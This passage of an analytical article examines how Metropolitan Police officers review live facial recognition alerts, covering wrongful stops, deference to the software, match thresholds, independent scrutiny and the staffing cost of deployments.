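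If all 16 matches that officers rejected were wrong, human review caught slightly more than half of the 30 wrong matches. Officers also got better at spotting wrong matches. They acted on all of the first seven alerts for which a team was ready, although only one was right, and first rejected a match midway through the third deployment.

Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene". Officers reviewing alerts in the van sometimes radioed a description to colleagues while still comparing the photographs, and every time they did, somebody tried to stop the person. Radioing early gave the reviewers time to think, but a team waiting to stop people can easily take a description as an order. At Romford, when the reviewers disagreed, their policy was to intervene.

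Handheld devices made this worse. At the second Romford deployment, alerts went to the van and to officers in the street at the same moment. The street officers' review was supposed to catch mistakes, but they never rejected a decision to stop someone and frequently overruled decisions not to. They made the final decision at least five times and were right twice. One of the people wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street before staff in the van concluded that the match was not credible.

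Adding a second reviewer reduces wrongful stops only if both reviewers have to agree. Suppose two officers judge independently, and each would accept 40% of wrong matches. If both have to approve a stop, 16% of wrong matches lead to one. If either officer can order a stop, 64% do, which is more than the 40% with a single reviewer.

Time pressure explains much of the haste. In Stratford, officers stood directly under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a matched person reached them within seconds. Standing further away gives the reviewer more time to check the match but makes the person easier to lose. A person walking at an ordinary pace takes about 20 seconds to cover 30 metres. In Soho, one camera picture showed only a face, and officers had to search a crowded Leicester Square before Christmas for a blond man in his twenties.

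The trials also used a lower threshold, 0.55 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.64 in January 2026. Scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable, but at the Soho and Romford deployments, a threshold of 0.64 would have removed every wrong match and five of the eight correct ones. Today's software is probably better at telling faces apart, so the stricter threshold may now lose fewer correct matches. The Met's log does not record wanted people who walked past without an alert.

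### Good organisation or deference to the software?

The current figures are what a well-organised operation would produce. Officers are a short walk from the person, nobody has to find a free patrol car, and nearly every alert is correct. It makes sense for officers to act on almost all of these alerts, as it did for the participants in the chemical plant experiments who received mostly true alarms.

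But the figures would look much the same if officers had stopped checking. A reviewer who approved all 2,077 alerts without looking would have been right 99.5% of the time. Only the ten false alerts can show whether reviewers were checking carefully. Officers left four of those ten people alone, perhaps because a reviewer spotted the mistake or because nobody caught up with them. Ten cases are too few to show whether checking has improved since the trials.

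Better software also makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch, because it mostly confuses people who look alike. In February 2024, Shaun Thompson was on his way home from volunteering with a group that protects young people from knife crime when the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. Comparing the two pictures might well not have prevented the stop. Garbett writes that officers held him for 30 minutes and let him go only after he showed them a photo of his passport. Biometric Update reports that they had threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. A wanted man would also deny being wanted, so some check was reasonable, but the officers seem to have given the match far more weight than anything Thompson told them.

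Something similar happened in January 2026, when a search of stored images wrongly linked Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, to a burglary suspect. Such searches involve no live camera, and officers have no need to hurry. Police arrested Choudhury and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. But an officer who sees a photograph because software has already chosen it as a likely match isn't making a fully independent judgement.

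The Metropolitan Police tells its critics that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false live alert. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said there were 12 false alerts "last year" and called the technology highly accurate. If no false alert has led to an arrest, the identity check after the stop is working as a last safeguard, but people stopped by mistake still have to prove their identity in the street.

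No independent evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed alerts from the reviewer to the street, as Fussey and Murray did. Outside scrutiny has mostly concerned other matters. The High Court dismissed a challenge by Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch on 21 April 2026, finding that the Met's revised policy put sufficient legal limits on the technology. The National Physical Laboratory has tested the software. The data protection regulator published audits of five police forces in August 2026 and made 107 recommendations. The Met promised to evaluate the Croydon cameras itself, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert among 470,000 faces there.

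The Met could cheaply test whether reviewers defer to the system by occasionally showing them a camera picture beside a watchlist photo of a different, similar-looking person. The exercise would end before anyone used the radio. The share of these pairs that reviewers rejected would be a better measure of how well they check matches than another year of arrest totals.

### What it costs to have officers waiting

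The Met told Garbett that it could not give exact figures for how many officers a deployment needs because of the "dynamic nature" of deployments, and it does not add up the costs. A team needs at least someone to review alerts and enough people in the street to make a stop. The stop in Victoria took two officers, and the schoolboy's took five. Each arrest removes officers from the team. The first Romford deployment ended early because too many officers were dealing with arrests.

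The Met made 4.9 arrests per deployment in 2025, and the first four deployments of 2026 lasted about five and a half hours on average. As a rough estimate, a team of ten would therefore spend about 11 officer-hours on each arrest, and a team of 20 about 22, before anyone takes the suspect to a police station. That time may be well spent if it finds a violent offender who has moved house. It is harder to justify for someone who missed a court date many years ago, and Garbett gives an example of a woman wanted since 2004.

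Officers can also wait through a whole trial without getting a correct alert. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations in 18 deployments between February and July 2026, and got one alert, which was false. At the Met's rate of about one alert per 1,500 faces, they would have had more than 300. A shorter watchlist or a different crowd might explain the difference. The trial cost more than £320,000, or nearly £18,000 per deployment, and took nearly 100 hours of police time. That is only about five and a half hours per deployment, so the figure probably counts how long the cameras ran and not the combined hours of everyone present.

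The low number of alerts explains less of the Met's success than it seems to. Its first four deployments of 2026 produced one alert every 40 minutes, a rate not much lower than Willesden Green station's one every 26 minutes. But the police teams had fewer competing duties than the station supervisors, and their alerts nearly always identified someone on the watchlist.

The Met also turns on its Croydon cameras only when officers are there to respond. Oakland similarly wanted stolen-car alerts only when patrol officers had time for them. Limiting alerts this way suits a search for wanted people, who may well walk down the same street another day. A care home can't switch off its fall detection when the carers are busy, because a resident who has fallen needs help right away.

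A home or a station could instead assign one person on each shift only to answer alerts. Staffing that post around the clock takes about five employees, and on most nights the person would have little to do. A manager would be tempted to give them other work, which would bring back the competing tasks the post was meant to remove.

Posting responders close by is cheaper inside a building, where staff are rarely more than a few minutes away, and safer when they are offering help rather than making a police stop. To make stops safer, Fussey and Murray suggested that messages to the street team make clear whether they mean "watch this person" or "stop this person". Officers could then keep someone in sight while a colleague finished comparing the photographs.
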